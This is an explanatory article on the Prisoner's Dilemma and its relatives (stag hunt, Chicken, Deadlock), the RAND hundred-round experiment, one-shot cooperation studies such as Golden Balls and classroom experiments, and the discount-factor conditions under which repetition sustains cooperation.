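# The One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma as a Model of Real Interaction, and the Argument that Most Real Games Are Repeated

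## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the terms for repeated play

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. It is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have written about it for some seventy years, often to explain why people fail to cooperate when they would gain from it, as when two firms cut their prices until neither makes money, or two states each buy weapons because the other might. The usual objection is that the best-known form of the game is played once, by players with no further dealings, while firms and states mostly deal with each other for decades. How far this objection weakens the model depends partly on which game the players are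 in, which is determined by the order of four payoffs.

### Two suspects

The police hold two suspects in separate cells and have enough evidence to convict both of something. In Hofstadter's (1983) version, from *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the prosecutor makes each of them the same offer. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves five. If both confess, each serves four. They cannot communicate, and neither cares what happens to the other.

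Hofstadter writes years in prison as negative numbers, since each suspect wants fewer of them, and then adds 5 to every entry. This removes the minus signs without changing either suspect's preferences. Silence counts as cooperation with the other suspect, and confession counts as defection. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
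|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a standard letter. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator (5). R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate (3), and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector (0).

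If one suspect stays silent, the other gets a payoff of 3 for staying silent too and 5 for confessing. If the first confesses, the other gets 0 for staying silent and 1 for confessing. Confessing, or defecting, is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is better for a player whatever the other does. Neither suspect has to guess what the other will do or know what the other wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument "requires only that each player knows his own payoffs".

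The other suspect faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both confess and each gets 1. If both had stayed silent, each would have received 3. Letting them talk beforehand would not change this outcome on its own, because a suspect who has promised silence still gains 2 by breaking the promise if the other keeps it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, since either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting from mutual cooperation, and when only one player defects, the other can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises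 both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. The game's only equilibrium is therefore also its only outcome that allows a Pareto improvement.

In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters, T > R > P > S, and not their exact sizes. The inequalities T > R and P > S make defection dominant, and R > P makes mutual defection worse for both players than mutual cooperation. Many harmless situations have this order. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Bill, who owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps. This is ordinary trade without enforcement, which suggests that any working market has some way to overcome or avoid the dilemma.

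### Three games that resemble it

Swapping any two neighbouring letters in the order T > R > P > S produces a different game, with different advice for the players. There are three such swaps, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to illustrate them all.

If R and T change places in the ranking, so that R > T > P > S, the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave his post to chase hares. Writers also call it the assurance game, the trust dilemma or the coordination game, though they use "coordination game" for a wider family of games too.

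| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, a hunter who expects the other to cooperate has no reason to defect, because cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields only 3. But a hunter who expects the other to leave his post should leave too. There is therefore no dominant strategy, and the two pure-strategy equilibria are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperation can fail if the hunters lack confidence in each other. With these payoffs, a hunter should stay at his post if he thinks the chance that the other will stay is better than one in three, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player should defect even if he is certain the other will cooperate.

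Chicken reverses the order of the two lowest payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that T > R > S > P. Two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving is cooperation, and both do worst if neither swerves.

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so the two pure-strategy equilibria are the outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't. Against someone who will drive straight, swerving brings 1 and driving straight brings 0, so a player wins if he can convince the other that he is committed to driving straight, which is defecting in this game. The same threat is pointless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other player was going to defect anyway.

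Swapping R and P gives Deadlock, T > P > R > S. An example is two countries that each want a new weapon so badly that they would rather both have it than neither.

| Deadlock | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant and both players defect. But there is no dilemma here, because no agreement to cooperate would give both players more than the 3 they each get by defecting.

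This matters when applying the models, because mutual defection can occur in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in Deadlock, and in a stag hunt between two hunters who don't trust each other. An observer who sees two rivals arming can't tell from that alone which game they are playing. He has to find out how they rank the outcomes, above all whether each would rather cooperate with a cooperator or exploit him (R against T), and whether each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R against P).

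### From one round to many

Hofstadter also tells the dilemma as a story about a buyer and a dealer who must trade in secret. Each leaves a bag at an agreed spot in a forest and collects the other's bag from another spot. They will never deal with each other again. Leaving an empty bag is then the dominant choice for both, by the same reasoning as for the prisoners. Hofstadter then changes the story so that the two agree to make the exchange once a month for life.

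One month's exchange is the stage game. The repeated, or iterated, game is the whole series, in which the same two players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. A one-shot game is a stage game with no later dealings that depend on what the players did in it.

Repeating the game greatly increases the number of strategies, because a strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan that covers every possible history. A player in a single round has two strategies. In a two-round game, he needs an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round, which makes 2 × 2⁴ = 32 strategies. One that is common in the literature is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Strategies like this make cooperation possible among selfish players, because a defection now can lower the defector's later payoffs.

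The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives the next round relative to this one. It combines the player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If the buyer values a point next month at 0.95 of a point today, and believes that the arrangement has an 80 per cent chance of lasting until then, his δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Mutual cooperation for as long as the game lasts is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ), or 12.5 points, while mutual defection throughout is worth about 4.2. If δ is zero, these totals fall to 3 and 1, the payoffs of the one-shot game. Experimenters can set the probability of continuation directly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) varied it while their subjects played against robots programmed to follow grim trigger.

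For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. Our payoffs meet this condition, since 6 > 5. Turn-taking earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, while steady cooperation earns 3. If T were 7 and the other payoffs stayed the same, turn-taking would earn 3.5. The order T > R > P > S would still hold, but mutual cooperation would no longer be the best the pair could do, and it would be unclear which behavior should count as cooperation in a model.

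The condition also has some bearing on single rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when T is large enough, two players who randomise privately can both expect more than R. With T at 7, if each cooperates with probability 5/6, each expects about 3.08 points.

### The experiment at RAND

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, tried a game of this kind on two colleagues, Armen Alchian of the University of California, Los Angeles, and John D. Williams of RAND. They wanted to know whether people would settle on a Nash equilibrium, and they picked a case in which doing so would cost the players money. Alchian and Williams played the game 100 times in a row and could communicate only through their moves. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports the payoffs, which were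 in pennies. Alchian chose the row.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

The two men had unequal stakes, but both sets of payoffs satisfied T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Constant defection, the equilibrium, would have given Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents over the hundred rounds. Constant cooperation would have given Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents, respectively.

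Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a student project page that draws on William Poundstone's book about the dilemma. The only split of the rounds that exactly fits both these counts and the earnings Roth reports has both men cooperating in 60 rounds and both defecting in 14. Mutual cooperation was therefore by far the most common result, though the theory predicted none.

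The unequal payoffs had a lot to do with the rounds in which they failed to cooperate. Williams saw the point of cooperating immediately, and Alchian saw it after about ten moves. But steady cooperation paid Williams twice as much as Alchian, who kept defecting now and then to even up the totals. The LessWrong forum post *fairness vs goodness* reproduces some of the comments both men wrote as they played. Williams took the defections for bad faith and punished them ("I'll teach him the hard way"), while Alchian complained that Williams wouldn't share. So some of the defections were part of a dispute over how to divide the gains, which the basic logic of the dilemma leaves out. The end of the game looks closer to the textbook account. According to the Stanford page, both men cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100, when neither could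 retaliate any more.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that players tend to choose Nash equilibrium strategies, and in favour of a rule of thumb by which people split the difference. They showed the work to Nash, whose comments appear in their report. He objected that the experiment amounted to "one large multimove game" and not a hundred separate trials of a small one, because the players were reacting to each other throughout. He suggested that they test the single game by rotating the partners and telling no player what the others had chosen until all the trials were over.

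Nash was right about this, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the experiment about people who meet once. His defence of the theory is less complete. He conceded that, strictly, constant defection was still the only equilibrium of the 100-round game, because the players knew which round was the last. (The argument is backward induction, reasoning from a known last round back to the first.) But he argued that a pair of grim-trigger strategies comes very close to equilibrium over 100 rounds, and is a true equilibrium if the stopping point is uncertain or if the game is endless and later payoffs count for less. He thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back through, so he expected players to behave roughly as if the end were open, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". This fits Alchian and Williams's play rather well, though Nash had seen their results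 when he wrote it. It also depends on a claim about what real people can work out, which was not part of the theory that Flood and Dresher set out to test. They printed his comments and kept to their own interpretation.

The experiment was only exploratory and couldn't settle much, since it involved one pair of players with less than two dollars at stake between them. Its influence on method was clearer. A few years later, Nash and three co-authors, reporting on experiments with other games, advised against having the same players play each other repeatedly, because subjects tend to treat repeated plays as a single, more complicated game. Roth regards this advice as one of the lasting principles of experimental design.

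Albert Tucker, a mathematician and Nash's teacher, made up the story of the two suspects to explain Flood and Dresher's game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates the notes containing the story to May 1950, four months after the hundred-round experiment. Most people now know the game as a single choice, but in its first recorded test it was played repeatedly.

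## When the single-round model fits, and what people do then

A real situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The players rank the outcomes T > R > P > S, counting everything they care about.
- Neither player can see the other's move and answer it before it takes effect.
- The two players will not deal with each other again.
- Nobody who will matter to them later is watching.
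- They cannot sign a binding contract or pay each other to cooperate.

If one of these fails, the players are in a different game, and defecting may no longer be the best choice.

### What each condition rules out

The payoffs have to include any concern the players have for each other. The economist Francis Edgeworth represented this concern with a "coefficient of effective sympathy", a positive number by which a player multiplies the other's payoff before adding it to his own. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) mentions such sympathy as one possible reason people cooperate in experiments. The table below applies the coefficient to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, using the same value for both players.

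| Weight on the other's payoff | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 4 | Cooperation is dominant |

The game becomes Chicken once the weight each player puts on the other's gains passes 1/4, and cooperation becomes dominant once that weight passes 2/3. Two people who value each other's gains at half their own would still exploit a cooperator, but each would rather be exploited than have both defect.

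The game changes differently if a player has no sympathy for the other but dislikes coming out ahead, losing half a point for every point by which he out-earns the other. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to him, less than the 3 he gets for cooperating. Against a defector he still prefers to defect, which gives him 1 instead of 0, so two such players are in a stag hunt.

The condition about answering moves can fail in two ways. In the milder case, one player moves first and the other sees the move before choosing. If both care only about their own points, they still defect, because the second player gains by defecting whatever the first does, and the first can work this out. The order does matter if the second player tends to return cooperation. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people play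 eight games of this kind online, each with different payoffs. Few second movers kept to the rule of cooperating only with a cooperator through all eight games. Most changed their strategy from game to game, and they returned cooperation more often when defecting would gain them little or greatly reduce the first mover's payoff.

The change is larger when both players can see each other's moves and revise their own. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over a ten-hour day, and each player needs an hour to notice a defection and respond. A player who defects at the start of the day earns at a rate of 5 for one hour and 1 for the other nine, an average of 1.4, compared with 3 if both had kept cooperating. A shorter delay would lower his average further, and with no delay neither player could get T. This is in effect a repeated game with very short rounds.

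If the two players will meet again, they are in a repeated game in the ordinary sense. The prospect of later rounds deters a player from defecting only if the other player can find out and respond.

Players who will never meet again may still have to deal with people who saw what they did. If a reputation for cheating loses a defector more than 2 points' worth of business, he does better by cooperating whatever the other player does. A contract that penalizes defection works the same way. Side payments can also help. Charness and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs could sustain mutual cooperation once each player could commit in advance to paying a partner who cooperated.

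The model also requires both players to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" version in which either player can stay out, and both then receive a payoff between P and R. If staying out is worth 2, a player who expects the other to defect should stay out rather than defect, so defection is no longer dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Two people who distrust each other will stay out and get 2 each, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation but more than the 1 from mutual defection.

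### Some candidates

In Tucker's story, the prosecutor creates several of these conditions on purpose. He keeps the suspects in separate cells so that neither can respond to the other's choice, and no court would enforce a contract between them to stay silent. He has less control over the other conditions. Accomplices often have friends in common, and a suspect who goes to prison may have to live among people who dislike informers.

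A market seller and a tourist who will never return seem to fit better, since they won't deal with each other again. But they both face the dilemma only if both can cheat, as when the seller can wrap up a fake and the tourist can pay with a forged note. More often the tourist pays with real money and only the seller can choose whether to cheat. The tourist chooses whether to buy, and a wary one declines. He may also be able to inspect the goods first, dispute the card payment afterwards, or write a review that the seller's next customers will read. The single-round model is most useful here when the tourist can't judge the goods and nobody could trace the seller.

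Doping in sport fits the single-round model when it stays secret, even if the same rivals compete for years. If two rivals both take a drug, their chances against each other stay roughly the same and both bear the health risks, so both would prefer that neither took it. Yet each gains an edge by taking it, whatever the other does. An athlete who can't tell whether his rival doped last season can't respond to it this season, so each chooses much as he would in a single round. Drug tests change the game by exposing doping so that it can be punished with a ban. The payoffs may also vary between athletes. One who would take no pleasure in beating a clean rival with a drug is in a stag hunt, and will stay clean if he believes that others do. One whose body responds unusually well to the drug might prefer that everybody took it, which would give him the payoffs of Deadlock.

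On any given day, two owners of petrol stations on opposite sides of a road face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each could draw customers from the other by cutting his price, and both lose money if both cut. In most countries, competition law also stops them from signing a contract to keep prices up. But each owner can see the other's price, can change his own within the hour, and will be there tomorrow. A price cut brings in extra customers only until the owner opposite matches it, so the single-round model leaves out most of what each owner has to think about. The model would fit better if they were submitting sealed bids for one large order, such as a year's fuel for the town's buses.

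The model fits worst when either player can change his choice at any time. Suppose the two suspects sit in the same room, either can confess whenever he likes but can't take it back, and the prosecutor treats two confessions alike, whichever came first. A suspect who confesses will then see the other confess a moment later, so he gets 1 instead of the 3 he could have had by staying silent as long as the other did. A deadline can bring the dilemma back. If the offer expires at nine o'clock and a suspect can confess one second before, too late for the other to respond, the last second is a single-round game, however long the two have been watching each other.

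In these cases, whether the players are strangers matters less than whether either can find out about a defection in time to respond.

### What the payoffs measure

The condition on payoffs is the hardest to check, partly because writers disagree about what the numbers represent. Many economists hold a "revealed preference" view, in which saying that an outcome has more utility for someone means only that he would choose it. If someone understands the rules and deliberately cooperates, then he was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because his choice shows that his payoffs had a different order. The economist Ken Binmore is a well-known defender of this view. Under this view, players defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma by definition, so an experiment can't refute that claim and can only show whether a particular situation was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

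Other writers use "payoff" to mean something an observer can measure separately from the choice, such as money or years in prison. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "material payoffs" and makes no claim about how they relate to utility. Under this definition, a player who cooperates gives up some of the payoff, and that choice needs an explanation.

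Either usage works if a writer keeps to it. Writers go wrong when they fill the table with prison terms and then treat defection as logically inevitable, which it is only if the numbers are utilities.

The revealed-preference account also has more content than it may seem to, because a person's other choices can show how he ranks the outcomes. If he cooperates after seeing the other player cooperate and defects after seeing a defection, he prefers R to T and P to S, so he is in a stag hunt. The second movers in the experiment by Baader and colleagues did this in some games but not in others. The same person can therefore be in a stag hunt at one set of stakes and in a Prisoner's Dilemma at another, even though the money payoffs have the same order in both. One difficulty with this test is that seeing the other player cooperate may create a wish to return the favour, which he wouldn't have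 had if both had moved at once.

Schwarz, in *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, a post on his philosophy blog, argues that people forget about this dispute when they turn to repeated games. In his example, two players choose 100 times, with payoffs of $15, $10, $5 and $0 in each round. One player expects the other to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. He would make $1,005 by cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting, but $510 by always defecting. If he wants as much money as possible, he should cooperate for those 99 rounds. But in a true Prisoner's Dilemma he should defect whatever he believes about the other player, so those rounds can't have been true Prisoner's Dilemmas.

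Schwarz says the same holds if utility measures how strongly a player desires an outcome, which is how philosophers more often use the word. Players in a series of true Prisoner's Dilemmas should defect every time, and this follows without backward induction. He concludes that there is nothing interesting to say about repeating a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

Schwarz's objection affects what the payoffs are called more than it affects the results. The theory of repeated games needs a quantity that adds up from round to round and players who care about its total. Schwarz accepts that a theorist can stipulate this for money, as long as the theorist says so and doesn't call the payoffs in each round utilities. But the stipulation excludes some players, because it requires that the value of one round's payoff not depend on what happens in the others, a property called separability. Schwarz finds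 this somewhat plausible for money and implausible for many other things, since whether someone prefers water to wine depends on what else they are having. Separability can fail for money too. In the RAND experiment, Alchian defected from time to time because Williams was ahead, so the same penny must have been worth more to Alchian in some rounds than in others.

### Split or Steal

The British game show *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009, ended each episode with something close to a single-round dilemma, for far larger sums than laboratories pay. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 287 of its 288 episodes. Each episode began with four strangers, who voted two players off after rounds of bluffing about how much money they held. A partly random draw then set the jackpot, which averaged £13,416, with a median of £4,300 and a maximum of £100,150.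 The two finalists talked briefly, then each secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, they shared the jackpot equally. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

For a jackpot of J, T is J, R is J/2, and P and S are both zero. Stealing pays more than splitting if the other player splits and the same if the other player steals, so splitting is only weakly dominated. In money terms, the game therefore has three Nash equilibria, while the strict dilemma has one. Every outcome except mutual splitting is an equilibrium, because a player who splits when the other steals would gain nothing by stealing too.

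Of the 574 finalists, 52.8 per cent chose to split. Both players split in 31 per cent of the episodes, one did in 44 per cent, and neither did in 25 per cent. The last two outcomes are equilibria of the money game, so about seven episodes in ten ended in equilibrium, even though more than half of the contestants chose the dominated option.

Contestants split 73.4 per cent of the time when the jackpot was £500 or less. The rate fell to about 45 per cent for larger jackpots and was essentially flat above £1,500. At the average jackpot, with a 45 per cent chance that the opponent splits, splitting costs a player about £3,000 in expected winnings, so a low cost can't fully explain why contestants split. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants split more often over small jackpots because a few hundred pounds looked like "peanuts" beside what they might have been playing for. In the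 early episodes, doubling the largest jackpot that contestants could have played for raised the rate of splitting by more than 12 percentage points when the actual jackpot was the same. The effect faded as later contestants had more chance to watch the programme and learn what a normal jackpot was.

About half of the finalists explicitly promised to split, and they were some 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others. Finalists who received a promise were no more likely to split, and possibly a little less likely, although a promise should have persuaded them if they saw the game as a stag hunt. This suggests that most of those who split weren't simply waiting for reassurance. Grudges had a clearer effect. Finalists whose opponent had earlier tried to vote them off were about 21 percentage points less likely to split, though there were only 28 of them.

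The programme fails the condition that nobody who matters later is watching. A contestant who expected the other to steal lost no money by splitting, and looked generous in front of his friends and employer. The researchers raise this possibility, and add that a contestant might also fear looking like a fool. Nobody knows which pressure was stronger, so the 53 per cent can't be treated as the rate at which unobserved strangers cooperate.

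### One choice in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have no audience and usually no conversation, but participants play for much less money. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) uses 29 sessions of one-shot games between strangers from Mengel's data, reported in 16 papers, and gives an average cooperation rate of 37 per cent.

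Mengel asked whether fear or greed does more to prevent cooperation. She measured risk by the share of P that a player loses by cooperating with a defector, (P − S)/P, and temptation by the share of T that comes from exploiting a cooperator, (T − R)/T. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, risk is 1 and temptation is 0.4. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and temptation explained almost nothing after she controlled for risk and the gains from cooperation. In a post for the LSE, she applies this to *Golden Balls*, where temptation is high but splitting carries no financial risk, because a player whose opponent steals gets nothing either way.

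Gächter and colleagues dispute this. Some of the 73 games behind Mengel's result had P equal to S, and two were actually Chicken. When they kept only the 36 games that satisfied both T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, the estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. This also removed half the data, so on its own it is weak evidence that risk doesn't matter. So they ran new experiments with eight games that varied risk, temptation and the gains from cooperation separately. In the experiment closest to the single-round model, 1,609 people recruited online each played one game once. Cooperation ranged from 47 to 64 per cent. It rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and neither risk nor temptation had a detectable effect. Much of Mengel's finding may come from games that, like *Golden Balls*, are borderline Prisoner's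 Dilemmas or fall outside the definition.

The online figures may overstate how often attentive people cooperate. Most of the online participants expected the other player to pick the option labelled A, whatever the payoffs. The researchers had assigned the labels at random, so anyone who chose by label would have pushed the cooperation rate towards 50 per cent. University students who played all eight games, without learning any results until the end, cooperated 28 to 49 per cent of the time.

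The experiment by Charness and colleagues is simpler and cleaner. They brought 348 people into a classroom at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in groups of 22 to 34, and each person made one choice against an anonymous partner. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1. R varied between groups:

| Payoff for mutual cooperation (R) | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| $3 | 23% |
| $4 | 34% |
| $5 | 51% |
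| $6 | 60% |

Defecting earned more money in all four games, whatever the partner did. If people cared only about money, the size of R shouldn't have affected their choices, but it affected them a great deal. The low cooperation rate at $3 may partly reflect the pair's combined earnings. Two cooperators make $6 between them at that level, while a defector and his victim make $8, so even someone who wanted to maximize the pair's total earnings had no clear reason to cooperate.

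Some of the cooperation in such experiments is probably error. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016) reports cooperation rates of 29 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40 per cent in Chicken and 46 per cent in the stag hunt. In a fourth game, cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did, but people still defected 20 per cent of the time. If they chose against their own interest just as often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, error could account for about two-thirds of the cooperation there. But some of those who defected in the fourth game may have done so on purpose, to finish ahead of the other player.

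Error can't easily explain the results at Santa Barbara. People may make more mistakes when a mistake costs less, and cooperating with a cooperator does cost less as R rises. But a player who wants money and sometimes makes mistakes should still choose the better-paying option more than half the time, and when R was $6 only 40 per cent did. Charness and colleagues also found that participants with higher cognitive skills cooperated more, although they expected less cooperation from others. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cooperate because they don't understand the game.

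Arigapudi and colleagues explain cooperation in single-round games without relying on kindness or on error in the usual sense. In their model, a newcomer to a large population tries each option twice, against randomly chosen strangers, and then keeps whichever earned more points. If he meets one cooperator while cooperating and none while defecting, cooperation earns him 3 + 0 = 3 points and defection 1 + 1 = 2, so he becomes a cooperator. Defection would have earned more against every one of those opponents, but he can't see that from his own results. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a population that learns this way settles at roughly a quarter cooperating. If people try each option only once, cooperation disappears.

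This may describe how people form habits in a new town or job, but it can't describe what happened in the Santa Barbara classroom, where nobody could try anything twice. At most, the participants brought such habits with them. Charness and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people apply norms learned in repeated dealings to a game with no second round. Some evolutionary accounts trace the tendency much further back.

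### Individual choices and joint outcomes

These experiments refute the prediction that people will always defect in a single round when the money payoffs have the order T > R > P > S, but not the dominance argument, which applies to players who rank the outcomes in that order after considering everything they care about. Somebody who knows only the money at stake can't tell whether the players rank the outcomes that way. The size of the payoffs also matters, although the single-round theory uses only their order, because people reliably cooperated more when the gains from cooperation were larger.

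The model predicts the outcomes of pairs better than the choices of individuals. If 37 per cent of people cooperate and pairs form at random, both players cooperate in only 14 per cent of pairs. One exploits the other in 47 per cent, and both defect in 40 per cent. Even at the 60 per cent rate that Charness and colleagues found with R at $6, the players in nearly two-thirds of random pairs would not both cooperate. A population can therefore contain many cooperative people and still lose most of the gains from mutual cooperation.

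In *Risk and Temptation*, an earlier version of the meta-study that covered 89 experiments, Mengel (2015) found that fixed partners cooperated more than strangers only in games with high risk and low temptation.

The implications for firms and states are less clear. The subjects were individuals deciding about their own winnings, usually a few dollars. A manager or a minister decides on behalf of other people, who may replace him if he gives up an advantage out of sympathy for a rival. His payoffs could be closer to the material ones than a student's are, though none of these experiments tested this. If they are, the single-round model would describe him better than it describes the subjects.

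## How repetition makes cooperation stable

In a repeated game, a selfish player has to compare what he gains by defecting once with what he loses in later rounds if the other player then stops cooperating. Which is larger depends on the discount factor, δ.

### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose the buyer and the dealer in Hofstadter's forest both play grim trigger. If the buyer always leaves a full bag, he gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If he cheats today, he gets T once, and the dealer defects in every later month. The buyer can then do no better than defect too, so he gets P from next month onwards, and his total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying honest is at least as good as cheating if

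R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator, T − R, is what the buyer gains in the month he cheats. The denominator, T − P, is that gain plus R − P, his loss in each later month because cooperation has ended. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain and the monthly loss are both 2, so the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. The buyer does no better by cheating if next month counts at least half as much as this month. At δ = 0.75, honesty is worth 12 points and cheating is worth 5 + 3 = 8, while at δ = 0.4 honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

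The buyer can't do better by cheating later. After fifty honest months he faces the same future as he did at the start, so if he couldn't gain by cheating then, he can't now. This step fails if the players know which round is the last. The dealer's threat is also credible, because once either of them has cheated, each expects the other to defect from then on, and the best reply to that is to defect. The equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, meaning that the players would want to follow their strategies after any history, including one in which somebody has cheated.

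No punishment is harsher than grim trigger in this game, so 0.5 is the lowest δ at which two selfish players can sustain constant cooperation. Milder punishments require more patience. A tit-for-tat player, for example, copies his opponent's last move. An opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − S = 3 in the next round. The later loss deters him only if δ is at least 2/3.

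Tit for tat's threat to retaliate is also not always credible. Suppose δ is 0.75 and one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting from then on, and retaliating is worth about 11.4 points, compared with 12 for overlooking the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes for this reason that tit for tat is generally not subgame perfect, although two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is high enough.

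### A stag hunt between strategies

The derivation assumed that the dealer was playing grim trigger. He might instead be planning to leave an empty bag every month whatever happens. If each player must choose between these two strategies before the first month, and δ is 0.75, their total payoffs are as follows.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
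| **Always defect** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

A grim-trigger player who meets a constant defector gets 0 in the first month and 1 in every month after that, for a total of 3. The defector gets 5 in the first month and then 1 a month, for a total of 8.

These payoffs form a stag hunt. Grim trigger is the best reply to grim trigger (12 against 8), and constant defection is the best reply to constant defection (4 against 3). If R and T now stand for total payoffs over the whole game, R exceeds T only when δ is above the threshold of 0.5. At δ = 0.4, T would still be larger, and the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

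Repetition therefore adds a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. A player who is certain that the other will defect in every round can't gain by cooperating in any of them, so two patient players who understand the game perfectly may still defect forever because each expects the other to. Talking beforehand can help them, though it couldn't help the two suspects, because in the repeated game a player who expects the other to keep a promise to cooperate wants to keep his own.

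The table includes only two of the possible strategies, which makes the cooperative equilibrium look more stable than it is. A player who always cooperates also earns 12 against grim trigger. Some players in a grim-trigger population could therefore drift into unconditional cooperation without earning less, and if enough did, a constant defector who arrived later would do very well.

### How confident a player has to be

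A player who uses grim trigger against a constant defector loses P − S, or 1 point, compared with always defecting. He loses it only once, because he defects from the second round onwards. Against another grim-trigger player, at δ = 0.75, he gains 12 − 8 = 4 points over always defecting. He should therefore use grim trigger if he thinks the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is better than one in five. If the other player is equally likely to use either strategy, grim trigger earns 7.5 points on average and constant defection earns 6.

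The possible gain shrinks quickly as δ falls, while the possible loss stays at 1 point.

| δ | Gain from grim trigger if the other plays it too | Chance of that needed to make it worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Never worth trying |

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2018, call cooperation "risk dominant" if grim trigger is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. In terms of the four payoffs, this requires

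δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 3/5 for the payoffs used here. Between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who has no idea what the other will do is better off defecting.

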